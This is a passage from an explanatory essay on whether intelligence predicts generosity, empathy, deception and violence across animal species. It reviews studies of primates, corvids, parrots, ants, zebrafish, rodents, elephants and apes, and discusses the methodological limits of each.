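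The experimenters ran the second control, in which no animal could reach the food, only for groups that were still delivering food in more than 40% of trials at the end. Marmosets and tamarins passed both controls, so these small-brained monkeys probably did not give food away by mistake.

The human participants were three kindergarten groups in Zurich, with children aged four and a half to seven. Their teachers stayed out of the room so that the children would not share just to please them.

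### Shared care against brain size

Burkart and colleagues compared eight possible predictors of giving. They used brain size as a proxy for cognitive ability, and life in groups that keep splitting up and re-forming as a proxy for self-control, because species that live this way do well on tests of it. To measure tolerance, they offered each group 35 pieces of favourite food, one at a time, and recorded how evenly the animals shared them. They also noted whether each species hunts cooperatively and whether it forms strong bonds between males, between females or between mates. The last predictor was a score for allomaternal care, which is care of the young by animals other than the mother.

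They ranked these predictors by the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which measures how badly a statistical model fits the data and adds a penalty for each quantity the model estimates. The penalty is larger in small samples. Lower values are better, and only the differences between models matter. If one model's AICc is higher by Δ, the data support it e^(−Δ/2) times as strongly as the other. A difference of 2 is minor, but a difference of 10 means the worse model has less than a hundredth of the better model's support. Allomaternal care had the lowest AICc, and the table shows how much higher the other predictors scored.

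| Predictor | AICc difference without humans | AICc difference with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Allomaternal care | 0 | 0 |
| Bonds between mates | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |
| Groups that split and re-form | 23.8 | 29.4 |

The scores of the brain size and care models differed by 19.9, which means brain size had about 1/21,000 of the support that care had. Each model in the table had a single predictor, so the penalties cancel out and the difference reflects only how well the models fit the data. Across the 14 nonhuman species, brain size left roughly four times as much of the variation in giving unexplained as care did.

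Among the nonhuman primates, species with larger brains tended to give less, a weak but statistically significant association. This is probably not because large brains make animals selfish. Marmosets and tamarins have very small brains for monkeys, but they also share a great deal of infant care. When Burkart and colleagues put care and brain size in the same model, only care had a significant effect. Adding the children, who have large brains and gave generously, removed the negative trend, and brain size then predicted giving no better than cooperative hunting did.

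Bonds between mates were the next best predictor after care, so the researchers checked who fed whom. If bonding were the cause, mates should have fed each other most. In the sakis, a South American monkey, the male never delivered food to anyone. Marmoset mates fed each other less often than chance would predict. Only the lion tamarin pair favoured each other, and they passed on 37.5% of that food to an infant. When the experimenters removed the breeding female from this group, the others still delivered food in 90% of trials, compared with 98.6% before.

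### Few species and fewer separate histories

The team tested only one group for eleven of the fifteen species. The chimpanzee score comes from a single group of 29 animals, and the lion-tailed macaque score from a group of six. One unusually tolerant or bad-tempered animal could shift a species' score.

Shared ancestry is a bigger problem. Critics point out that cooperative breeding occurs in only two branches of the primate tree, humans and the marmoset and tamarin family. The three members of that family in the sample may have inherited both shared care and generosity from one ancestor, in which case they provide one piece of evidence rather than three.

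Burkart and colleagues used phylogenetic regression, which is meant to correct for the resemblance between related species. The size of the correction depends on a setting called lambda, which runs from 0, where species are treated as unrelated, as in ordinary regression, to 1, where the resemblance is fully allowed for. They estimated lambda at or near 0 in most analyses and concluded that ancestry hardly mattered. But such estimates are unreliable in small samples, so McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, fixed lambda at 1 in a study of 24 primate species. Burkart and colleagues had only 14 or 15 species, so their estimates near 0 are weak evidence that the marmoset family counts as three independent cases.

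Humans evolved shared care independently, so they matter more to the argument than one extra species usually would. The children's score was 0.85 standard deviations from the best-fit line for the other primates, so humans were not an outlier. This is encouraging for the cooperative breeding hypothesis, but the test is not very demanding, and the children came from one Swiss city, where adults had presumably taught them to share for years.

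The evidence that brain size doesn't explain generosity in primates is stronger than the evidence that shared care does. If intelligence alone made primates generous, the apes and macaques should have done well in the test, and they didn't. But a small effect of intelligence among species with equal amounts of shared care would be hard to detect in a sample like this one.

### Help on request and joint work

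The test measured only whether animals gave without being asked. Chimpanzees did poorly, although the Kyoto experiments had found that they often hand over a tool when a partner asks for it. Burkart and colleagues accept that other great apes may also help in response to signs of need, and argue that this ability therefore cannot explain why humans cooperate so much more.

Species might rank differently if they were compared on how often they help when asked. In an experiment that Marshall-Pescini and colleagues review, orangutans could pass their partner tokens that were worth food, and they handed over a valuable token 80% of the time when the partner pointed. Marmosets give readily without being asked, but in one test they pulled less when a companion was reaching for the food. Apes might therefore do well in a comparison based on requests, which defenders of a link between intelligence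 and kindness could cite. But responding to a request may need more understanding than pulling a handle for the group, so a high score could reflect ability as much as motive.

Even for chimpanzees, the evidence on whether requests prompt help is mixed. In one of the token experiments in the same review, chimpanzees were less likely to choose the option that fed both animals if the partner begged than if it reached for the food or did nothing in particular.

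Working together for a shared reward is a different kind of cooperation, and a small-brained monkey again did best. *To Merge or not* (Miss, Santharuban and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two animals sit side by side, each in charge of one drawer. One sound means the left drawer holds the reward, and another means the right. If the animal in charge of that drawer pulls it, both get food. The task is harder when the sound for one drawer comes from the other side, because an animal tends to respond to a sound from its own side even when it's the partner's turn. To succeed, the animals must keep the two roles apart when necessary.

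Ten marmosets were more successful at this than seven capuchins and seven Tonkean macaques, which both have larger brains. Only the marmosets exchanged looks with their partners between hearing the sound and acting. Both animals gained from every correct choice, so the result is evidence about coordination but not generosity. It also covers only three monkey species.

### Crows and ravens

The primate test can be repeated in bird families where shared care evolved separately. About 40% of species in the crow family breed cooperatively, and they belong to several branches of the family. In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) tested 72 birds from eight species, in 11 groups. They replaced the handle with a perch on a seesaw. Food came within reach at the other end only while a bird sat on the perch.

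Brucks, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality*, used the same apparatus with 39 parrots of four species. The table shows the share of food each group delivered in the last two test sessions. The crow family figures count only deliveries by birds that passed the control conditions, while the parrot figures count all deliveries, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

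| Species | Cooperative breeder | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | yes | 98% and 64% (two groups) |
| Carrion crow | yes, but not always | 57% |
| New Caledonian crow | unknown, presumed not | 70% and 0% (two groups) |
| Eurasian jackdaw | no | 33% |
| Common raven | no | 21% |
| Large-billed crow | no | 16% |
| Rook | no | 2% |
| Siberian jay | no | 0% and 0% (two groups) |
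| Eclectus parrot | yes | 98% |
| Blue-headed macaw | no | 94% |
| Galah | no | 78% |
| African grey parrot | no | 25% |

In the crow family, cooperatively breeding species landed on the perch more often than the others, even after Horn and colleagues accounted for shared ancestry. But the sample included only two cooperatively breeding species, and the effect came mainly from females. When the researchers repeated the female analysis eight times, leaving out a different species each time, they got the original result only twice.

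Among males, birds from colony-nesting species landed more often, and this held in all eight repetitions. Horn and colleagues suggest that shared care and colonial nesting both require birds to tolerate others near the nest. That fits the idea that selection against aggression can lead to generosity without shared care.

Horn and colleagues did not measure intelligence, but their scores offer little support for the idea that intelligence predicts giving. Ravens, which have matched great apes on several cognitive tests, delivered about a fifth of the food. New Caledonian crows are famous for making tools. One group of three delivered 70% of the food, while another group, which had only two birds, delivered none. A juvenile made 95% of the first group's deliveries, so a species' score can depend almost entirely on one bird.

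### Parrots and the African grey puzzle

The parrots gave more freely than most of the crows, and the eclectus, the only cooperative breeder among them, ranked first. But that result comes from five birds in one aviary, and the test for an effect of cooperative breeding was not statistically significant (p = 0.091). Territorial species landed on the perch more often than the colonial galah, the opposite of what Horn and colleagues found in male crows.

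Some parrots also exploited the procedure. Birds could feed themselves on every sixth trial, and stepping on the perch ended a control trial early. Two eclectus parrots and two galahs learned to step on it repeatedly to reach their next meal sooner. With these birds excluded, the share of trials in which eclectus parrots fed a companion fell from 99% to 49% over the five sessions. Brucks and colleagues report that their main results stay similar without these birds, but the fall shows that a rewarded habit can easily be mistaken for generosity.

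African grey parrots did worst of the four species, even though researchers have compared some of their mental abilities with those of young children. In an earlier experiment, paired birds could pass each other tokens exchangeable for food. African greys helped their partners, while blue-headed macaws did not. But in the group test, the macaws scored 94% and the greys 25%.

The greys may have been no less willing than before. They landed on the perch in every trial, and in the first two sessions they delivered 85% and 93% of the food. Deliveries then fell steeply. Brucks and colleagues suspect that a few birds took over the apparatus and kept others away from the food, since greys were the least tolerant of the four species when feeding. When the researchers repeated the test some weeks later, greys delivered 82.5% and galahs only 46.7%, so the two species swapped places in the ranking.

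In *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm* (Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues, 2019), eight parrots chose between a token that fed only the chooser and one that also fed its partner. When the same bird always chose, it showed no preference for the generous token. When partners took turns, they chose the generous token more often and tended to match each other's last choice. This looks like returning a favour, but the control conditions suggested that the parrots had not fully understood what the tokens did.

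African greys therefore look generous, indifferent or willing to trade favours, depending on the method and the week of testing. Most of the species comparisons above rest on one group and one test, so they should carry a wide margin of error. The pattern that has held up best in both primates and crows is that species in which others help parents raise their young tend to score high. Blue-headed macaws and one group of New Caledonian crows also scored high, though neither species is known to have such helpers.

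### Cooperation in very small brains

Social insects cooperate on a scale that no ape except humans approaches, though an ant's brain has well under a million neurons. The African ant *Megaponera analis* raids termite nests, where termite soldiers often bite off the raiders' legs. *Wound treatment and selective help in a termite-hunting ant* (Frank, Wehrhahn and Linsenmair, 2018) reports that nestmates carry the injured home and lick their wounds, often for minutes. About 80% of injured ants died within a day when researchers isolated them, compared with about 10% of those treated by nestmates.

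The ants even seem to practise triage, since they leave the worst injured behind. This happens because a lightly injured ant gives off a chemical signal for help and tucks in its remaining legs so that others can carry it, while an ant that has lost five legs thrashes about and its helpers give up. No ant needs to judge who can be saved, or to feel anything for the injured ant. Workers are close relatives that rarely breed, so an ant that saves a nestmate helps its own genes spread through the colony.

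Group life may even allow insects to manage with less brain tissue. In *Distributed cognition and social brains*, O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues (2015) compared the mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain most involved in learning and memory, of 29 species of solitary and social wasps. The social species had relatively smaller mushroom bodies, though colony size made no difference among them. The researchers suggest that colony members can rely on information from one another, whereas a solitary wasp must find prey, build a nest and provision it by herself.

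Insects cooperate, so cooperation does not require high intelligence. Intelligence might still bring a different kind of cooperation, such as help that an animal adapts to what a stranger needs. That would be closer to what Goertzel and Sutskever have in mind.

### Intelligence and deception

Intelligence might also make animals better at exploiting one another. Primatologists call it *tactical deception* when an animal benefits by using a normal behaviour where another animal is likely to misread it. In a well-known case, a young baboon screamed as if under attack near an adult that had food. His mother chased the adult away, and he ate the food. In another report, a chimpanzee heard a rival behind him and got rid of his nervous grin before turning round.

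Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne asked other primatologists for observations of deception and catalogued them. After adjusting for how much researchers had studied each group, Byrne and Whiten (1992), in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates*, found disproportionately many cases in baboons and especially in chimpanzees. They had no records for lemurs and their relatives. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, found that species with a larger neocortex deceived more often, again after adjusting for research effort. Neither the size of the rest of the brain nor group size had a significant effect. National Geographic's *Machiavellian Monkeys* gives the number of species in that study as 18.

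Primate species with a larger neocortex appear to deceive more, but species with larger brains don't give more to others. Anyone who extends a trend from animals to more intelligent beings would have to extend the trend in deception too.

McNally and Jackson offer a different explanation, in which deception comes from cooperation. They consider three kinds of animal. Conditional cooperators help others but refuse to help known cheats. Honest cheats never help and don't hide it. Deceivers never help either, but conceal it at a small disadvantage to themselves.

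Suppose that receiving help adds 1.5 to an animal's score and giving help subtracts 0.5, so two cooperators each gain 1 per round. Cooperators mistakenly help even a known cheat 20% of the time, so a cheat that doesn't deceive them averages 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Suppose also that deception subtracts 0.1 and fools a cooperator 80% of the time. The deceiver gets help in 84% of rounds, because cooperators who see through it still help by mistake 20% of the time. It averages 0.84 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.16, more than a cooperator gains. If deception works only half the time, the deceiver averages 0.8 and cannot spread.

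If deceivers spread until few cooperators remain, concealment still takes effort but gains them nothing, so honest cheats replace them and cooperation collapses. Deception can last only if it becomes less effective as it becomes more common, for example because cooperators learn to spot it. If its success rate equals the share of the population that isn't deceiving, the numbers above lead to a stable population of half cooperators and half deceivers, which honest cheats can't invade.

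Under the model, species with more ways of cooperating should deceive more. McNally and Jackson scored 24 nonhuman primate species, giving each a point for each of three behaviors: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Species with higher scores deceived more often, both in the wild (p = 0.010) and when observations of captive animals were included (p = 0.005). Relative neocortex size had no significant effect in the same analyses.

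This doesn't refute Byrne and Corp, because with 24 species and rough measures, the neocortex estimates are too uncertain to rule out a real effect. Coalitions are also a questionable sign of kindness, since primates often form them to attack a third animal. Still, in both studies, the primates we might pick out as clever or cooperative also have more records of deceit.

### How far to trust the records

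All of these comparisons depend on events that observers happened to notice and write down. In one, a baboon under attack suddenly stood alert and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they spot something important, such as a predator. In *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, the psychologist Roger Thomas objects that nobody can be sure the observer saw everything that mattered; the baboon may have heard something, for example. Thomas thinks behavioural science should not accept anecdotes as data at all.

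Observers' expectations could also produce the pattern across species. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) raised the possibility that chimpanzee research attracts people who are keen to find cleverness. Suppose chimpanzees and lemurs deceived equally often, but chimpanzee observers recorded half the cases and lemur observers a tenth. Chimpanzees would then appear to deceive five times as often. Adjusting for the number of published papers would not correct this, because the bias is in how much observers record per hour of watching. The same bias could affect the cooperation scores, since people who expect a species to be socially sophisticated may report more food sharing as well as more deception.

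Researchers who look for deception also find it in animals with much smaller brains. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* (2016) lists reports from birds, hoofed mammals, foxes and squirrels, and *Catch me if you can* (2024) suggests that wild mice may use deception to dodge. Some deception may need little insight into other minds. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) reports that macaques that hide their mating from others keep their distance rather than get out of sight. An animal could learn to do this from repeated interruptions, without any idea of what others can see.

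The contrast between chimpanzees and lemurs is large, and studies with better methods may still find it. They may not find smaller differences, such as those between monkey species. McNally and Jackson call their own comparison initial support rather than an authoritative test, and suggest observing animals while they cooperate. Their model predicts more deception where helpers give up more. Researchers could test this within a single species, using the same observers throughout.

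## Empathy and violence across species

A marmoset that feeds its companions may be responding to how they feel, or it may just be disposed to hand out food. The group service test can't distinguish between the two because it records only whether the food arrives. Empathy requires the animal to register another's emotional state and act differently because of it. Whether clever species do this more than simple ones depends on which part of empathy researchers measure.

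### Layers or separate dimensions

In the best-known model of animal empathy, the primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston compare empathy to a Russian doll, in which each outer layer depends on the ones inside it. *Validating Rat Model of Empathy for Pain* lists three layers. The innermost contains emotional contagion and the copying of movements, such as contagious yawning. The middle layer contains concern and consolation, and the outermost contains perspective-taking and targeted helping, which is help fitted to what the other needs. The core mechanism is that seeing another animal in some state activates the observer's own brain patterns for that state.

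This would make Goertzel's claim precise. If intelligence adds layers around a core that many animals share, a more intelligent species should have all the empathy of a less intelligent one, and more.

In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) argue that empathy does not develop in a fixed order. For example, people with psychopathy can be very good at working out what others think while feeling little concern for them, and an anaesthetist can see that a patient is afraid and calm them without becoming afraid too. Preston and her colleagues reply that people with narcissistic personality disorder, another supposed counterexample, can still share feelings, though less strongly or with less motivation. Newen and colleagues answer that such people may have this capacity but often manage without it.

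They propose a profile with five dimensions instead. Three cover what an animal registers about another's feelings, situation and point of view. The other two are behavioural flexibility and social coordination, which includes cooperating, consoling and helping others at some loss to itself. They use published studies to rate four or five abilities in each dimension as absent (0), weakly present (2) or strongly present (4), then average the ratings for that dimension. Humans score 4 on all five. They calculated the rodent figures below, and the other figures apply the same formula to their ratings.

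| Dimension | Rats and mice | Dogs and wolves | Crow family | Great apes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering feelings | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Registering the situation | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Perspective-taking | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Behavioural flexibility | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

Apes score highest or tie for highest on every dimension, but this doesn't by itself show that intelligence brings empathy. Behavioural flexibility includes tool use, self-control and reversing a learned rule, which researchers also use to measure intelligence, so a total score would rise with intelligence partly by definition. On registering feelings, the dimension closest to shared emotion, dogs and wolves score as high as apes, and the four groups differ much less than they do on perspective-taking.

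The ratings also favour well-studied animals. An ability that nobody has tested counts as absent, and each group gets the highest score of any of its species. Researchers don't seem to have given many species a standard test of empathy, like the one Burkart's team used for unasked giving, so the components have to be judged from separate experiments, most of them on one or two species.

### Shared fear in zebrafish

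Emotional contagion should need less thought than any other form of empathy, and zebrafish are a good test of this because their brains have only about ten million neurons. An injured zebrafish releases a substance from its skin that makes others dart about and then freeze. Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish*, placed a fish next to a tank holding four strangers and added either the alarm substance or plain water to the strangers' tank. The observer could see the strangers but not smell the substance. Ordinary fish froze more when their neighbours were in distress.

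The team then tested fish with mutations that disabled either the hormone oxytocin or one of its two receptors. These fish did not freeze significantly more when their neighbours did. When the researchers injected oxytocin into fish that could not make their own, the response returned. Oxytocin also affects shared fear in mice, so Akinrinade and colleagues suggest that fish and mammals inherited the mechanism from an ancient common ancestor.

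A fish might freeze because it copies another fish's movements, without registering any emotion. To test this, the researchers showed each fish two videos of the same stranger, one on either side of the tank. In one video the stranger swam normally, and in the other it repeatedly darted and froze. Both screens then showed the stranger swimming normally, and the fish could approach either. Ordinary fish preferred the side where the stranger had been distressed. Fish without working oxytocin signals preferred the other side, although they had turned towards the distressed stranger as much as ordinary fish did.

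This is good evidence against pure copying, since there was no longer any distress to copy. It is weaker evidence that the fish recognised an emotion, because they may have remembered only that something important had happened on that side. The researchers say approaching a distressed fish may be prosocial, but this needs more evidence.

Oxytocin is also a poor marker of kindness. The biologist Hans Hofmann, quoted by the Associated Press (2023), compares it to a thermostat that determines what is socially important at a given moment, and so may lead an animal to court or flee. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* cites another experiment in which zebrafish lacking an oxytocin receptor developed social behaviour more readily. Catching a neighbour's fear helps a fish escape a predator, whether or not the neighbour escapes.

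### Rats that open doors

Helping is harder to explain as self-protection. In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate locked in a plastic tube. After several sessions, the free rat learned to open the door and did so quickly and deliberately. When a second tube held chocolate, rats opened both and usually shared the chocolate. According to Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, all the females learned to free their cagemate, but only about three-quarters of the males did. De Waal thought this difference might be a sign that empathy originated in maternal care.

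The free rat may have opened the door just for company. The original experiment tested this by having the door release the trapped rat into a separate space, and the free rats kept opening it. But those rats had already learned to open the door when it brought them company, so they may have continued out of habit. Silva and colleagues, in *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, found that rats that had freed companions kept opening the box when it was empty. Inexperienced rats that could release a companion only into a more distant chamber did not keep doing so.

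Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, question whether the trapped rat needs help. Rats and hamsters burrow, and a tube resembles a burrow. In an earlier experiment they describe, rats that had been locked in the tube for ten minutes later pressed a lever to get back in. In their own experiment, rats were locked in a tube over four sessions. When the door stayed open in the fifth, the rats still spent more time in and near the tube than chance would predict. If the tube doesn't distress the trapped rat, a free rat that opens it can't be responding to distress.

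Nugroho and colleagues also cite a test with a much smaller cylinder, in which the trapped rats struggled visibly and could not turn round. The free rats avoided the cylinder and never pressed the lever to open it, as we would expect if they caught the trapped rats' fear and wanted to get away from it.

Putting a rat in water gives a better test, since water doesn't resemble a burrow. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, describes an experiment by Cox and Reichel in which one rat is in a pool and a second, in a dry chamber, can pull a chain that lets the first escape into a third chamber. Rats pulled the chain even though the two couldn't meet there. Newen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that rats want more than company.

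Other results suggest that the helper's own distress matters. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that rats given an anxiety-reducing drug release trapped partners less often. Ben-Ami Bartal's team found that drugged rats still opened a tube containing chocolate, so they could still work the door. Together, the experiments make it likely that rats respond to a companion's trouble, as well as wanting company and liking tubes, but they don't show how much each motive contributes.

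Familiarity strongly affects whom rats help. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues found in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014) that rats freed strangers of their own strain but not strangers of another strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they freed strangers of that strain too. Rats raised from birth by another strain also helped strangers of that strain as adults. Upbringing changed whom the rats helped without making them more intelligent.

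### Mice and unconscious companions

In 2025 three research teams described how mice treat anaesthetised companions. Wenjian Sun, Li Zhang and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported in *Science* that mice first sniffed and groomed an unresponsive partner, then bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue. They did this more for familiar partners and stopped once the partner moved. Pulling the tongue opened the airway, and the unconscious mice recovered sooner. When the researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the companion usually removed it. Blocking oxytocin signals reduced the behaviour.

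The behaviour clearly helps, but the mouse may not intend to help. Different mice perform much the same sequence of actions, which suggests an inborn reaction to a partner that doesn't move. A mouse might also be trying to provoke a response because stillness disturbs it. Nest mates that revive each other would leave more descendants whether or not they understood their actions, as would ants that lick one another's wounds. Newen and colleagues include flexibility in their profile partly to exclude such reactions. A stronger test would be to block the usual method and see whether the mice find another.

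### Consolation in voles, elephants and apes

Consolation is friendly contact that a bystander offers to a distressed animal. De Waal and Filippo Aureli found it in chimpanzees but not in macaques, and suggested in 1996 that it might require an ape's understanding of others.

In a 2016 study, James Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of prairie voles, which are small rodents, and either gave one partner mild electric shocks to the feet or left it undisturbed. The other partner saw none of this, but when the pair reunited, it groomed a shocked partner for longer than an undisturbed one. The voles did this for familiar animals but not for strangers. When the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in a part of the brain called the anterior cingulate cortex, the extra grooming disappeared.

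They also tested meadow voles, close relatives of prairie voles, which did not groom a stressed companion more than an unstressed one. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and both parents care for the pups, whereas meadow voles usually do neither. This difference in grooming supports the view that care shapes motives, and is hard to explain by intelligence. But the comparison covers only two species, and other differences between them could be responsible.

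Large-brained animals also console each other. Joshua Plotnik and de Waal watched 26 captive Asian elephants in Thailand for nearly a year. When one elephant became distressed, others touched it with their trunks, often putting the tip in its mouth, and made chirping sounds. They did this far more often than in matched periods without distress. Bystanders also spread their ears and raised their tails as the upset elephant did, which looks like emotional contagion. But the elephants may all have been reacting to the same disturbance, and the study did not establish whether the touching calmed the distressed elephant.

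The same problem affects the evidence from chimpanzees, bonobos, dogs and birds. *Pain*, a review of how animals express and respond to pain, points out that contact after a fight may serve purposes other than relieving the loser's distress. For example, a bystander might be calming itself or protecting itself from the angry loser.

At a bonobo sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Zanna Clay and de Waal found that youngsters raised by their mothers consoled others more often than orphans did. This again suggests that early care matters, although the orphans had also suffered violence and captivity.

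### Seeing another's point of view

Perspective-taking is the component of empathy most clearly tied to cognition, as expected of an ability rather than a motive. Newen and colleagues divide it into several skills. The simplest is knowing what another can see. In experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred food that a barrier hid from its dominant rival. Ravens hide food from competitors. Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues found in 2016 that ravens hid it more carefully when a peephole was open and they could hear raven sounds, even though no other raven was there. They did this only after learning that they could look through the peephole themselves.

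Evidence that any animal knows *how* something looks from another's position, or understands false beliefs, is much weaker. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes a film in which an actor hid an object and someone moved it while a person wasn't looking. When the person returned, many of the apes looked first towards where the person would wrongly expect the object to be. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that simpler processes, such as memory for the events and attention to the actor's movements, could produce the same glances. Newen and colleagues rate the understanding of false beliefs as weakly present and still under debate in both apes and dogs.

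The main evidence for perspective-taking in rats comes from a game of hide-and-seek with people. The rats kept quiet when hiding but not when seeking, which suggests they are somewhat sensitive to what others can detect. Newen and colleagues therefore give rats a weak score for the simplest perspective-taking skill. They score the other skills zero, mostly because nobody has shown that rats have them.

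Of the four components, only perspective-taking clearly seems to increase with general cognitive ability, though dogs score as high as apes on it. Emotional contagion occurs in fish, and simple helping occurs in rats. Consolation occurs in voles and elephants but apparently not in most monkeys, which would probably outscore voles on most cognitive tests. Intelligence may make help more precise, since an animal can't hand over the right tool unless it knows what its partner needs.

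### Killing among mammals

If intelligence widened concern for others, one might also expect clever species to kill their own kind less. The largest survey of such killing is *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (José María Gómez and colleagues, 2016), which covers more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species, along with records from about 600 human populations. It reports the percentage of each species' recorded deaths that were caused by its own members. These include deaths from infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups, and for humans also war, murder and execution.

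On average, about 0.3% of deaths were killings by members of the same species. Roughly 40% of the species studied had at least one such killing on record. These killings were common among primates, rare or absent in bats and whales, and more frequent in social and territorial species.

The researchers also used the mammal family tree to estimate the figure for humans from those of our relatives. Their estimate was 2%, nearly seven times the mammal average and close to their estimates for the ancestor of all apes and the ancestor of all primates. They found a similar level in prehistoric human groups. Some later societies were far more violent than that and many modern ones are much less violent, which the researchers associate with changes in political organisation.

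These figures count against the idea that intelligence steadily reduces violence, since primates are among the more intelligent mammals and among the more lethal. They don't show that intelligence causes killing either, because Gómez and colleagues tested social life and territoriality but not intelligence, and primates are both social and territorial. Whales have very large brains and hardly any recorded killings of other whales, though such killings would be hard to observe.

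Another weakness is that the measure depends on deaths from other causes. If two species have the same number of killings but one loses twice as many animals to disease and predators, that species' percentage will be about half as high. The measure also counts infanticide the same as a killing in a fight between adults, although the motives may be quite different.

Meerkats had the highest figure, at about 19%, although they breed cooperatively. Part of this may be due to dominant females killing their subordinates' pups, which Hrdy also describes. Shared care can evidently exist alongside a lot of violence, so the hypothesis that shared care produces a wish to help needs limits. That wish may extend to the young an animal helps raise and to the others raising them, but not to rivals.

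### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos provide a closer comparison. Their lineages split between one and two million years ago, and the two species have brains of similar size and do about equally well on many cognitive tests. If intelligence determined how violent a species was, they should be about equally violent.

In *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (2014), Michael Wilson and 29 colleagues compared killings by the two species, using five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four bonobo communities. The records include 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which observers saw 58, inferred 41 from evidence such as wounds, and suspected 53. They include one suspected killing by bonobos. Four communities that killed at the chimpanzee rate, and were watched for as long as the chimpanzee communities, would have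 produced about 34. Researchers have watched bonobos for fewer years, but that is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

About two-thirds of the chimpanzee killings were attacks on members of other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered the victim eight to one. Wilson's team found more killings in communities with more males and in denser populations. Human disturbance did not explain which communities killed most, although some researchers had blamed such violence on people who fed the apes or cut down their forest. These findings fit the explanation that males kill competitors when they can do so at little risk.

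Bonobos kill far less often than chimpanzees, but they can still be aggressive. Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) followed individual males in three bonobo communities at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania. Male bonobos were involved in 2.8 times as many aggressive acts as male chimpanzees, and three times as many that included physical contact. In both species, more aggressive males mated more often. However, male chimpanzees were much more likely to attack together. Individual male chimpanzees may be less aggressive because a fight can draw in a rival's allies and turn deadly.

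Martin Surbeck and colleagues (2025) studied 30 years of records from six wild bonobo communities and found that 85% of female coalitions targeted males. Females tended to hold higher rank where they formed coalitions more often. The relative safety of bonobo life may therefore depend partly on the threat of force. Some biologists attribute it to a milder temperament, which they compare to the effects of domestication.

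Bonobos don't clearly console others more than chimpanzees do, either. Jake Brooker, Clay and colleagues reported in 2025 that bonobos and chimpanzees in African sanctuaries were about equally likely to comfort a distressed companion, and that individuals within each species differed considerably. Sanctuary animals have food, space and fewer enemies, so the two species might differ more in the wild. Still, a species that kills its neighbours can be as ready to comfort its own members as one that hardly ever kills, which a single score for kindness would hide.

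### When understanding serves harm

Many of the best tests of perspective-taking involve competition. Chimpanzees use their knowledge of what a rival can see to take food, and ravens use similar knowledge to protect food from theft. Chimpanzees on a raid must also judge whether a stranger is alone, but they can do this without imagining the stranger's fear.

Understanding others can help an animal act on any motive, whether kind or cruel. Suppose one of two things frightens a companion, and an animal must guess which. With no insight, it guesses correctly half the time. If better understanding raises this to 90%, a friend can avoid the frightening thing that often, and a bully can choose it just as often. Newen and colleagues make this point about people with psychopathy, whose skill at reading others helps them do harm because concern does not restrain them.

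Emotional contagion can limit violence, because an animal that shares its victim's distress has a reason to stop. *Understanding social attachment* describes rats that stopped pressing a lever for food when it shocked a neighbour, and rhesus monkeys that refused to pull a chain for the same reason. But an animal can also end its discomfort by leaving, as the rats that avoided the small cylinder did, and a hostile animal may not feel any discomfort.

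## Curiosity across species

Curiosity is more obviously connected to intelligence than empathy is. An animal that investigates its surroundings learns more about them, and one with a good memory can make better use of what it learns. But researchers have used "curiosity" to describe several kinds of behaviour, and a species can score high on one and low on another. Crows, for example, often invent new ways to get food but are very wary of unfamiliar objects.

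### Behaviour that looks like curiosity

*A transdisciplinary view on curiosity beyond linguistic humans* (Forss, Ciria and colleagues, 2024) defines curiosity broadly as "the intrinsically motivated acquisition of novel information", meaning seeking new information for its own sake. The definition doesn't depend on language, so it can apply to animals, babies and machines.

An animal that approaches something new may be interested in it, but it may also be hungry or unafraid. *Curious creatures*, a study of zoo animals, notes that animal researchers often call curiosity "exploratory behaviour" or "coping style". A coping style is a way of dealing with stress, which is different from a wish to find things out.

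Innovation is also ambiguous evidence of curiosity. British tits needed some skill to start pecking through the tops of milk bottles, but the cream is enough to explain why they did it. Play has no such reward, but an animal can play with an object without learning about it. For example, a kitten batting the same cork for the hundredth time is probably learning little about the cork.

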